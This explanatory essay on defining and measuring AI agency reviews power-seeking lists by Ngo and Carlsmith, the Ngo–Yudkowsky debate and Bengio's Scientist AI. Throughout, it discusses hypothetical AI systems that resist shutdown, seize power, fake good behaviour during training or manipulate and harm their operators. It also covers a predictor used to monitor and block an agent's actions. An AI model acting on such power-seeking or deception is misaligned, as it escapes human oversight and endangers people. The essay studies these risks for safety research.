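Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks only sorted data points and took no actions. The classifier was also given the networks' parameters, whereas the probes of GPT-OSS-20B used the model's activity while it was running.

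Another of their arguments is more persuasive. A mouse may find cheese by looking for anything yellow, without representing cheese. Whether it is "really" after cheese then depends partly on what else around it is yellow, so examining the mouse alone cannot settle the question. The same applies to the agent that learned to reach red doors.

These arguments show that a score depends on the choice of goal, variables and environment, but not that it is arbitrary, because two analysts who agree on those choices will calculate the same number. MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

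They recommend running agents together in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the agents want. This would suit cases with many interacting agents, where the existing formulas are weakest. They acknowledge that people keep finding new uses for AI agents, so a simulation built around current uses may miss the situations in which future agents do harm.

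## Lists of the properties that make up agency

How dangerous a system is depends on more than how strongly it pursues a goal. A thermostat pursues its target reliably, but it makes no plans, controls only a heater and can't represent the possibility of being switched off. Several theorists have therefore replaced the question "is it an agent?" with a list of properties. They describe each system by how much of each property it has, so a system can be high on some and low on others.

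### Two lists about seeking power

Ngo drew up his list in 2020 to work out which AI systems would try to gain power over people. The usual argument is that money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will seek them whatever it wants. Ngo thought this held only for agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit, and only if they followed the reasoning to extreme conclusions. His six traits describe such an agent:

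- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time ahead.
- Coherence: all of it works towards the one plan it judges best.
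- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change, instead of repeating the same behaviour.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo offered the list as a starting point rather than a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation program has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around congestion.

If a system lacks one of these traits, the argument about power loses a step. A physics model trained only on data about the outside world might understand a great deal without representing itself, so it couldn't infer that a shutdown would stop its work. A system without consequentialism might follow a rule against lying even when a lie would get a better result. One without scale has little use for resources whose benefits come in ten years, and an inflexible one may carry on with a plan that people have blocked. A system with poor coherence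 may abandon its plan halfway.

A system that lacks some of the six traits is not guaranteed to be safe. Ngo notes that it might lack many of them and still want power for its own sake, or people might give it power it did not seek. Conversely, a system with all six might aim to remain subordinate to humans.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what kind of system would have to exist before misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity. He gives three conditions, and his argument needs all of them.

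Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models fairly accurately represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

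A system without advanced capability might seek power, but it would probably not get enough to threaten humanity. A system that doesn't plan has no process for discovering that power is useful. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board, so it can't represent any benefit from controlling more computers.

Carlsmith was unsure how to classify AlphaStar, which carries out complex strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. He also leaned towards conditions that are necessary for the danger rather than sufficient, so a system could meet all three conditions and still be harmless.

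### Two lists about harm and regulation

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the harm that new systems might do. They also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control how their algorithms behave. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal that people give it without their specifying how.
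- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as though its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways to survey the research on a subject. A person with a search engine has to type queries, choose papers, read them and take notes. A more agentic system needs only the name of the subject and does all of these steps itself, so the user no longer chooses which papers matter. They distinguish agency from autonomy, which they treat as the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense, but they affect only the product they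 are making, so Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents.

If a system's impact is indirect, a person has a chance to stop a harmful action. If people specify every step, they can usually foresee what the system will do. If the system has no particular objective, its errors are less likely to add up, as Demski argued about systems that don't represent an objective. Long-term planning matters for systems that recommend videos or posts. A recommender trained to keep people watching for months has an incentive to change their tastes and beliefs, because users with different tastes may watch more. A recommender that considers only the next click has less incentive to do this.

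In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) asked how regulators and developers should adapt their oversight to different kinds of agent. They compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its levels are adapted from the standard scale for self-driving cars. At level 1 a system can do a single task automatically, at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight.

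Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. A scorer sets its level by judging whether the system's control is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people or physical. Constrained control of a simulation gives level 1, and each step up on either scale adds a level, so comprehensive control of a simulation and constrained control of a physical environment both give level 3. A system that can only observe gets level 0 in any environment.

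Goal complexity runs from one simple goal at level 1, through goals the system breaks into subgoals at level 3, to goals it generates for itself at level 5. Generality runs from a single task, through several kinds of task, to everything people can do with their minds.

In these lists, a low level of a property mostly justifies lighter oversight. Periodic review may be enough for a system with little autonomy, and basic controls may be enough for one confined to a simulation. Inspectors can check a system with a simple goal by comparing its outputs with its instructions. The harm from a specialised system will probably stay within one sector, although it may be serious there.

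### How the items correspond

| What the item concerns | Ngo | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what to do | Planning, consequentialism | Agentic planning | Long-term planning | Goal complexity | Ngo and Carlsmith match closely, the others in part |
| Understanding its own situation | Self-awareness | Strategic awareness | None | None | Similar names, but Carlsmith requires much more |
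| Acting without direction | None | None | Underspecification, directness of impact | Autonomy | Close match |
| Ability to change things | None | Advanced capability | None | Efficacy | Partial match |
| Reach in space and time | Scale | None | Long-term planning | None | Match on time only |
| Acting as if for an objective | None | None | Goal-directedness | None | Appears once, though Ngo uses the word for his whole list |
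| Unity of purpose | Coherence | None | None | None | Appears once |
| Adjusting to change | Flexibility | None | None | None | Appears once |
| Range of tasks | None | None | None | Generality | Appears once |

Shared names can refer to different properties. Chan and colleagues include long-range prediction in "long-term planning", so a climate model that forecasts the next century counts towards it. Carlsmith would say the model doesn't plan at all. Advanced capability and efficacy also differ, since the first compares a system's skill with that of people, while the second depends heavily on the tools and setting that people give the system.

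Many of the differences between the lists follow from the questions they were meant to answer. Generality matters to a regulator who has to decide whether a system needs rules for one industry or for many. Carlsmith has less need of it, because a system that excelled only at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous enough.

Carlsmith later lengthened his list in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separated the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning, because a language model might be able to plan without its output coming from a plan. He also required the system to carry out its plans, consider plans for gaining power, care about outcomes, and care about them far enough into the future for the power to be useful. For example, a system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers.

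These additions include properties similar to Ngo's coherence, consequentialism and scale. Two theorists asking nearly the same question arrived at similar items, but this is only weak evidence that the items aren't arbitrary, because Carlsmith had read Ngo's work and considered his own analysis close to it.

### Profiles of seven systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, two language-model systems and a Waymo self-driving car. Their levels can also be applied to a thermostat, a chess program such as Stockfish, and a commercial coding agent from 2026 that can edit files, run programs and use the web.

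| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Thermostat | 1 or 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess program | 3 | 1 or 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 2 to 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The thermostat could be rated level 1 for autonomy because it automates only one task, or level 5 because it does all of its work without oversight. The autonomy scale works better for cars, because people know roughly which tasks driving includes. The thermostat's efficacy is less ambiguous. It has constrained control over a physical room, so it gets level 3, surprisingly the same level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

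Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo only level 1, even though they describe its mastery of Go as complete, because it can't change the rules and affects only the results of games. That is reasonable, but another scorer could follow the same definitions and disagree. A chess program that wins nearly every game, for example, could be said to have comprehensive control of a simulated environment, which would be level 3.

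The coding agent's autonomy depends on how its user runs it. It is at level 2 if a person watches it work and may have to take over at any time, and at level 4 if it works alone overnight on tasks its user considers safe. A low level can therefore mean either that a system is unable to act alone or that nobody has allowed it to, and permission is much easier to change than ability.

The efficacy of an agent that deletes a company's customer records is hard to rate because its environment is neither mediated nor physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's environment as mainly mediated, but noted that it could act more directly through other software. A scorer who thinks a deleted database is as serious as a broken machine would choose the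 higher level.

The other two scores depend on how reliable a system has to be. An agent may break a large project into subgoals on one attempt and fail on the next, and the levels don't specify how often it has to succeed. To reach level 4 for generality, an agent has to succeed in most areas of human thought, so that score also depends on how the scorer divides those areas.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

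In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith describes two ways a system could pursue goals. A system with clean goal-directedness stores its goal separately from the machinery it uses to pursue that goal, such as its world-model and reasoning ability, so training could replace the goal and leave the machinery intact. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger. Nobody could draw a clear line between what such a system wants, believes and can do.

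Carlsmith considers this a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also take a cookie while walking past the jar without deciding to. Habits sometimes work better than reasoning. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although those instincts may fail in a different market. Systems with limited time that work in familiar conditions may therefore stay partly messy even when they become very capable.

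The items on these lists can be hard to mark as present or absent. An agent might plan carefully when it designs a program but follow a habit when a test fails, so "has planning" would describe only part of its work. The chess network Leela had a similar mixture of planning and habit. It would be more accurate to record the situations in which a system plans and how often planning determines what it does.

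Messiness also means that scorers can't always separate one item from another. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion distracts him and makes him gentler. A test of his ability on the farm would partly measure his values. Similarly, engineers who changed a messy AI system's goal might find that some of its skills had changed too.

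A messy system can still be dangerous, as people are, but its behaviour in new situations may not point towards any one goal. Carlsmith thinks confusion about this is one of the most likely ways for the whole debate about AI alignment to have gone wrong.

### Choosing between lists

There are many more lists than the four in the comparison table. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) narrowed over 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers on the governance of agentic AI. They found no generally accepted definition, and compared the situation to privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove called "a concept in disarray". Singapore's official framework for agentic AI, released in January 2026, acknowledges the lack of consensus and lists common features instead. Of the four sources in the table, only the paper by Chan and colleagues is among the 21, so people who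 write about the same systems may be working from quite different lists.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, adopts the four characteristics of Chan and colleagues but rewords them. Its version of long-term planning requires a system to solve problems by reasoning about them, making plans and carrying out those plans step by step. This sensibly excludes the climate model. But it also appears to exclude one of the original paper's main examples of harm, a recommender that training has shaped to influence users over months, if the recommender never makes an explicit plan.

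Carlsmith's list differs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's because the two serve different purposes, and no list has to be right for every purpose. But if two lists are both meant to predict harm, their purpose doesn't help a regulator choose between them.

Researchers could test such lists by having several people score the same deployed agents separately. If the scorers agreed, the researchers could check whether the scores predicted later accidents better than a single measure of capability. If the scores predicted no better, the profile would add little, which would support the single-quantity view. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating a measure for each dimension remains a large task. They suggest, for example, estimating goal complexity from how long people take to do the tasks a system can complete. Scorers would also need information that developers often don't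 publish. *The AI Agent Index* found that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

The published profiles give a little evidence that the properties can vary separately. The Waymo car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general. But the profiles cover only four systems, chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often such differences occur or whether they are becoming rarer.

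### Overlapping items and total scores

One improvement to a system can raise several scores at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase both autonomy and goal complexity, since a system that reasons well can get past obstacles without help and handle more complicated tasks. A reader of Ngo's list wondered whether a system needs self-awareness and planning before it can be consequentialist.

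Scale is especially hard to separate from the rest. Ngo explained that someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if this somehow requires bringing about world peace, because the goal only made sense in an ordinary context. Another reader compared two systems that both want to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. One thinks about the proof, while the other seizes power and turns the galaxy into a computer. Ngo would say that their goals differ in scale, but the reader thought they had the same goal and different amounts of agency. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so a scorer who counted both would count one difference twice.

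Overlap between properties does little harm in a description, but it matters if somebody adds up the scores. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, AlphaGo totals 7, ChatGPT-3.5 totals 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools totals 13 and the Waymo car totals 14. A thermostat with autonomy at level 5 gets the same total as ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the levels, and these totals show why nobody should, since full autonomy matters far more in a system that can form complex plans than in a device that can only switch a heater. Carlsmith avoids the problem by requiring all three of his conditions, so a very high score on one can't make up for the absence of another.

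Some systems can be ranked by agency without combining the dimensions into a total. Carlsmith points out that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, so it ranks as more agentic however the dimensions are weighted. Claude and the Waymo car both rank above AlphaGo for the same reason. The other three pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, so ranking them requires deciding how much each dimension matters.

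Even a complete profile leaves out the choices that a system faces. In his later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values keeping her job at 0, getting away with the theft at 6 after allowing for guilt and exile, and getting caught at −10. If she has an even chance of success, stealing averages −2 and she stays honest. If the company's security gets worse and her chance rises to 90%, stealing averages 4.4 and she steals, although her planning, coherence and values are the same. Carlsmith concludes that developers can make AI systems safer by changing their options as well as their motives.

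### When a low score reassures falsely

A system that scores low on a list can still do the kind of harm that the list associates with a high score. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that even simple prediction algorithms can have an incentive to shift users' interests, depending on how engineers train them. They also cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed substantially to higher housing costs across the United States. Each of its decisions may have seemed minor, but the combined effect could be large. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that a system's impact increases sharply when hundreds of millions of people use it, but their efficacy table has no separate entry for the number of users. They suggest that later versions could include the scale and speed of a system's effects.

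Low scores can also go out of date. A language model's profile changes when somebody gives it memory or access to other software, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in the settings where people use them. Scoring components separately is also risky, because the whole system may do things that no single part does. Carlsmith allows that a system made of many parts could plan even if none of the parts plans, and Ngo thinks a group of AI systems could pursue a goal together without any member being very agentic.

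The best argument for listing the properties separately is that developers can see where they could intervene. They can shorten the period over which a system considers consequences, restrict what it knows about its own situation or require a person to approve its actions. Each measure can reduce a particular risk, but developers need to test whether it has worked. A coding agent that needs approval for every command nominally has low autonomy, but it is effectively working alone if its user approves hundreds of commands a day without reading them.

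## Whether capability, planning and goal pursuit can be built separately

Developers can make an AI system safer by shortening the period over which it plans or restricting what it knows about itself, but this is practical only if the system keeps its useful abilities. The one-capacity claim implies that it often won't, because solving hard problems and pursuing goals depend on the same underlying ability. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in two long text conversations that Nate Soares moderated and that later appeared on LessWrong.

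### Ngo's proposal

Ngo suggested that people could build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less agentic. By agency he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. One of his examples was an AI that proves theorems far beyond human ability but has no goals about the world outside mathematics. He hoped that such systems could do research on AI alignment before anyone built more dangerous ones.

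His argument can be set out like this:

1. Humans combine understanding with a desire for power because evolution rewarded both, and not because either requires the other.
2. Training builds the traits that improve a system's score, and seldom builds complicated traits that don't.
3. Predicting data, proving theorems and answering questions reward understanding far more than they reward the long-term pursuit of goals.
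4. Therefore, an AI trained mainly on such tasks could understand far more than humans while being less agentic than they are.

In support of the first premise, Ngo pointed out that human ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other, but were not selected for doing science. Genes also carry very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn almost everything. Ngo thought, and Yudkowsky agreed, that these conditions had made humans more agentic and better at new tasks than they would otherwise be.

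For the second premise, Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might interpret the results brilliantly but forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because training had never rewarded long-term memory. He saw GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but had little agency and could not stay coherent for long. Yudkowsky replied that a limit in training does not reliably limit what the trained model can do. As he remembered it, another language model had been trained on passages of about 380 tokens, and its developers found that it could handle about 4,000.

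### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the conversation by announcing his main idea or key point, because what he says depends on where the other person disagrees. The steps below reconstruct one line of reply among several:

1. A problem is hard when very few of the possible actions or plans lead to a result that scores well.
2. Anything that reliably solves hard problems must be good at finding those rare actions or plans, however it works and whatever people call it.
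3. The ways of doing this that training is likely to find first are general, so they also work on problems that nobody intended.
4. Therefore, by default, an AI that can solve sufficiently hard problems has most of what it needs to bring about dangerous outcomes.

Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with cars. An AI that has only ever driven red cars will be able to drive a blue one as soon as something directs it to. An engineer could in principle build a driver that can handle only red cars, but the first red-car driver that training produces will probably be able to drive both. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that his conclusions hold only by default. He thought people could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a century in the future, but he didn't expect anyone to discover the necessary methods in time.

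Yudkowsky's evidence for generality came largely from human history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who made better handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the resulting brains later built nuclear power stations, even though selection had never favoured that skill. Ngo replied that this happened because each human generation has to learn its goals and skills anew. Engineers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned, so training may not favour general learners as strongly. The history of one species can't settle which of them is right, because competition, relearning in each generation and intelligence all occurred together.

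Yudkowsky used "search" to mean much more than an algorithm that generates and scores candidates. Ngo asked whether he accepted Demski's distinction between selection and control, and gave the example of a poet who thinks only a few words ahead but ends up with a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at search. He suggested picturing an AI as a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but he considered it at least as dangerous as a mind that wants paperclips, because the danger comes from the work a system does, regardless of how it does it.

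This position is consistent, and it resembles his measure in bits, which also ignores mechanisms. But it supports only the first two steps. The third step is a claim about which mechanisms training will find, and a time machine provides no evidence about which ones it will find, because nobody trains a time machine. Natural selection has produced results that score extremely high in bits, but its ability to do so does not extend to chess.

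### A planner for imaginary situations

Ngo then described an AI that, given an imaginary scenario and a goal, writes a plan that would work in that scenario. It has to reason about consequences, but it doesn't choose its words to bring anything about. He therefore distinguished the ability to solve problems from the use of that ability to choose actions that achieve goals.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that cared only about imaginary cases was possible and would be somewhat safer. But he argued that a user could enter the real world as the scenario and follow the plan, and the user and the AI together would then be pursuing the goal. Soares raised the objection that describing a plan still differs from carrying it out, and Yudkowsky replied that a single line of code would remove that difference. He also thought that training might not produce such a planner, just as evolution had not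 produced humans who care only about leaving descendants.

He was right that the planner would be easy to convert, which matters a great deal if many people have access to it. Part of Ngo's distinction still holds after conversion, because somebody else supplies the goal. A system that pursues whatever goal its user enters can be misused, whereas one that has acquired its own goal may resist its user.

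Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without understanding mathematics in the general way that worried him. He also thought that an AI that only analysed observations it had played no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that designed experiments. Ngo agreed that when a system is extremely capable, it is hard to reason about anything except its task. They still disagreed about systems only slightly more capable than humans. Ngo asked whether training could produce one that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI designing nanotechnology spent 1% of its effort on how to kill its operators, the result would be fatal.

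Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard a task has to be before capability, planning and goal pursuit can no longer be separated. Both sides accepted that they can be separated on easy tasks and worried that they might not be on the hardest ones, but neither had a way to measure where that point lies.

### The argument from plan search

A LessWrong post, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tries to explain what Ngo had found unconvincing. It paraphrases a conversation between its author and John Wentworth, who asks the reader to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues as follows:

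1. Nearly all the plans fail.
2. Most of those that work involve gaining resources or power, because these help with almost any large project.
3. Most ways of gaining power harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan chosen only for its effectiveness has no reason to respect them.
4. Therefore, a system that finds a plan likely to work will probably find a harmful one, even if it only prints the plan and has no wish to carry it out.

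Someone could read each plan and reject the bad ones. Wentworth's partner in the conversation replies that the reader may not recognise a harmful plan and may have to read a vast number of plans before finding a good one.

The argument has the same weakness as a score in bits that counts every outcome as equally likely. A claim about "most plans" means little unless we know how likely the system is to produce each plan. Suppose harmful plans that work outnumber harmless ones by 1,000 to 1. A system that picks a working plan at random will almost always pick a harmful one. But if a model trained on human writing is 100,000 times as likely to produce each harmless plan as each harmful one, 100 out of every 101 working plans it produces will be harmless. This protection weakens when no human has solved the problem, because human writing contains few plans that would work. It weakens further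 if engineers use best-of-n sampling to find the plan that seems most effective.

A commenter, evidently Ngo, tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. These included beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the United States and then the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. He granted that it probably holds for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore needs another premise to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

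One commenter replied that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Playing chess is easy for a computer and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a large company is both hard and entangled. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level rather than at tasks half or ten times as difficult. Another commenter argued that a company selling a real product in a competitive industry must outwit its rivals, and that a system able to do this is close to realising it could outwit people in general.

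Someone else defended the chess version, arguing that an oracle asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might recommend asking him how his trip to Madrid went, because he had an affair there and would rather lose than have it exposed. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the range of options matters more than the name of the task. A chess program can only produce legal moves, however well it searches. Engineers can similarly restrict a mathematical system by accepting only formal proofs, but they cannot easily list the acceptable steps for founding a company.

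Science seems to lie between these cases, because parts of it can be isolated. Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to predict how proteins fold. He admitted he could not have foreseen that DeepMind's specialised system AlphaFold 2 would do it by 2021 with far less general intelligence than a human. This supports Ngo's view that people can separate some hard scientific problems from the rest, although it doesn't show that they can do so for alignment research.

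Ngo also described his hope in terms of which abilities arrive first. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI might do these in the opposite order. He said agency meant something close to being comparatively better at tasks like taking over the world. This makes his claim easier to test, since researchers can observe which abilities systems acquire first. But as Ngo acknowledged, it gives no assurance about a system that is better at everything.

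### Theorems about what competence requires

In his second step, Yudkowsky claims that success at hard tasks requires something inside the system. Mathematicians can prove claims of this kind if they define success precisely, and recent papers contain such proofs for world-models.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can contain several subgoals in sequence, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is its failure rate.

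They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. Suppose a robot has to deal with a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. Before pushing ten times, the robot must commit to one of two goals set by a tester, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If k is 6, the robot does best to choose "more than 6", which happens 65% of the time. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, at 62%. The tester can therefore estimate roughly how often the door opens from the value of k at which the robot switches, even if nobody finds a part of the robot that stores this number.

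If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, with a failure rate of 0.2, the limit is 0.36 at depth 5 and 0.07 at depth 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need a depth of 801 for the same limit of 0.07. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world-model if it achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible success on very long goals.

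A second theorem, by contrast, shows that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This is consistent with the thermostat, which does its job without a world-model.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

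*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops several of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, may see only part of the state, and needs to do well only on average. Nayebi reduces prediction to bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the agent bets against it a fraction w of the time. Its chance of winning is 0.9 − 0.8w, compared with 0.9 for the best policy, so its relative loss is about 0.89w. An agent that loses only 4% must therefore make the right bet more than 95% of the time.

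The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two corridors look identical at the end, but the exit has a 90% chance of being on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that doesn't remember which corridor it came down has to bet the same way in both, so on average it wins half its bets when it could have won 90%, a relative loss of 44%. An agent with a smaller average loss on such a test must be using memory to tell the corridors apart.

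Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent makes the same choice whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi shows that a tester can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. Another paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), also extends the world-model theorem beyond fully observed environments.

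These results support Yudkowsky's view that competence requires certain structures inside the agent. They do not show that an agent must have a goal of its own, because the tester supplies the goals in both papers. The robot at the door will try for "at most 6" or "more than 6", whichever it is given, and the theorems don't cover what it would do without a goal. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world-model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

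The proof begins with an agent that is good at achieving goals and concludes that the agent has a world-model. Ngo's proposal would be impossible only if the reverse were true, and anything with a good enough world-model had to pursue goals. A weather simulation is a counterexample, though Yudkowsky could reply that it is not general enough to matter. He could also cite the same paper's remark that an accurate world-model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, which makes a predictor a useful part for anybody who wants to build an agent.

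Nayebi comes closest to deriving something like motivation. If the correct bets depend on a hidden condition that persists across tasks, a successful agent must track it. Nayebi compares the resulting internal variables to the emotional and bodily states that influence an animal's behaviour across many activities, but does not claim that the agent feels anything. An agent can also track a condition without wanting it to change. For example, it may need to register that its battery is low because this affects which bets will win, but the tests still determine what counts as winning.

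One comparison even supports splitting competence into parts. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must know what causes what. An agent that only has to achieve new goals in a fixed environment can do without some of this knowledge, such as which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Adapting to new goals and adapting to new environments are therefore different abilities.

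### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has started a research programme to build AI that understands the world without being an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning what it is able to do. They propose to keep the intelligence and remove the goal-directedness. The resulting system, Scientist AI, would have a world-model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

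*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training data would let an AI system explain what people say and do without imitating them. If a company claimed in a press release that a drug is safe, the data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. That the drug is safe would be a separate statement, and the system would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence. If someone wrote that they wished to survive, the system would likewise treat this as a fact to explain and would have no reason to adopt the wish.

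Their second requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after publishing its forecasts could learn to make them come true, for instance by announcing that one candidate will win and so discouraging the other's supporters. To avoid this, Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data. The 2025 proposal adds the precaution of asking what would happen in an imaginary world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

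Such a predictor could supervise an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the probability of harm with and without the patch, and the surrounding software would block the installation if the difference was too large. The 2026 design measures this difference in log-odds. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by 2.3, and a system with a limit of 1 would block the installation. *AI Safety* treats this as one safeguard, to be combined with independent checks and operational controls.

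### How safe a predictor would be

Yudkowsky's objection to the planner for imaginary situations also applies here, and Bengio and colleagues accept it. Anyone can turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They think preventing this would require technical, security and legal measures. Their proposal therefore addresses unintended goals that arise inside the system, but leaves open how people will use a powerful predictor.

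It is harder to tell whether the predictor could become powerful without doing dangerous work internally. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that designing experiments requires planning, since someone has to search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The 2026 version also has an Explainer, which proposes statements that might help to answer a question, as a proof sketch helps in judging a conjecture. This is a search in Yudkowsky's broad sense, but it looks for explanations that improve a prediction, and their score doesn't depend on what happens in the world afterwards. That difference is important if the score is what makes a search dangerous, but much less so if general skill at searching is dangerous whatever the score.

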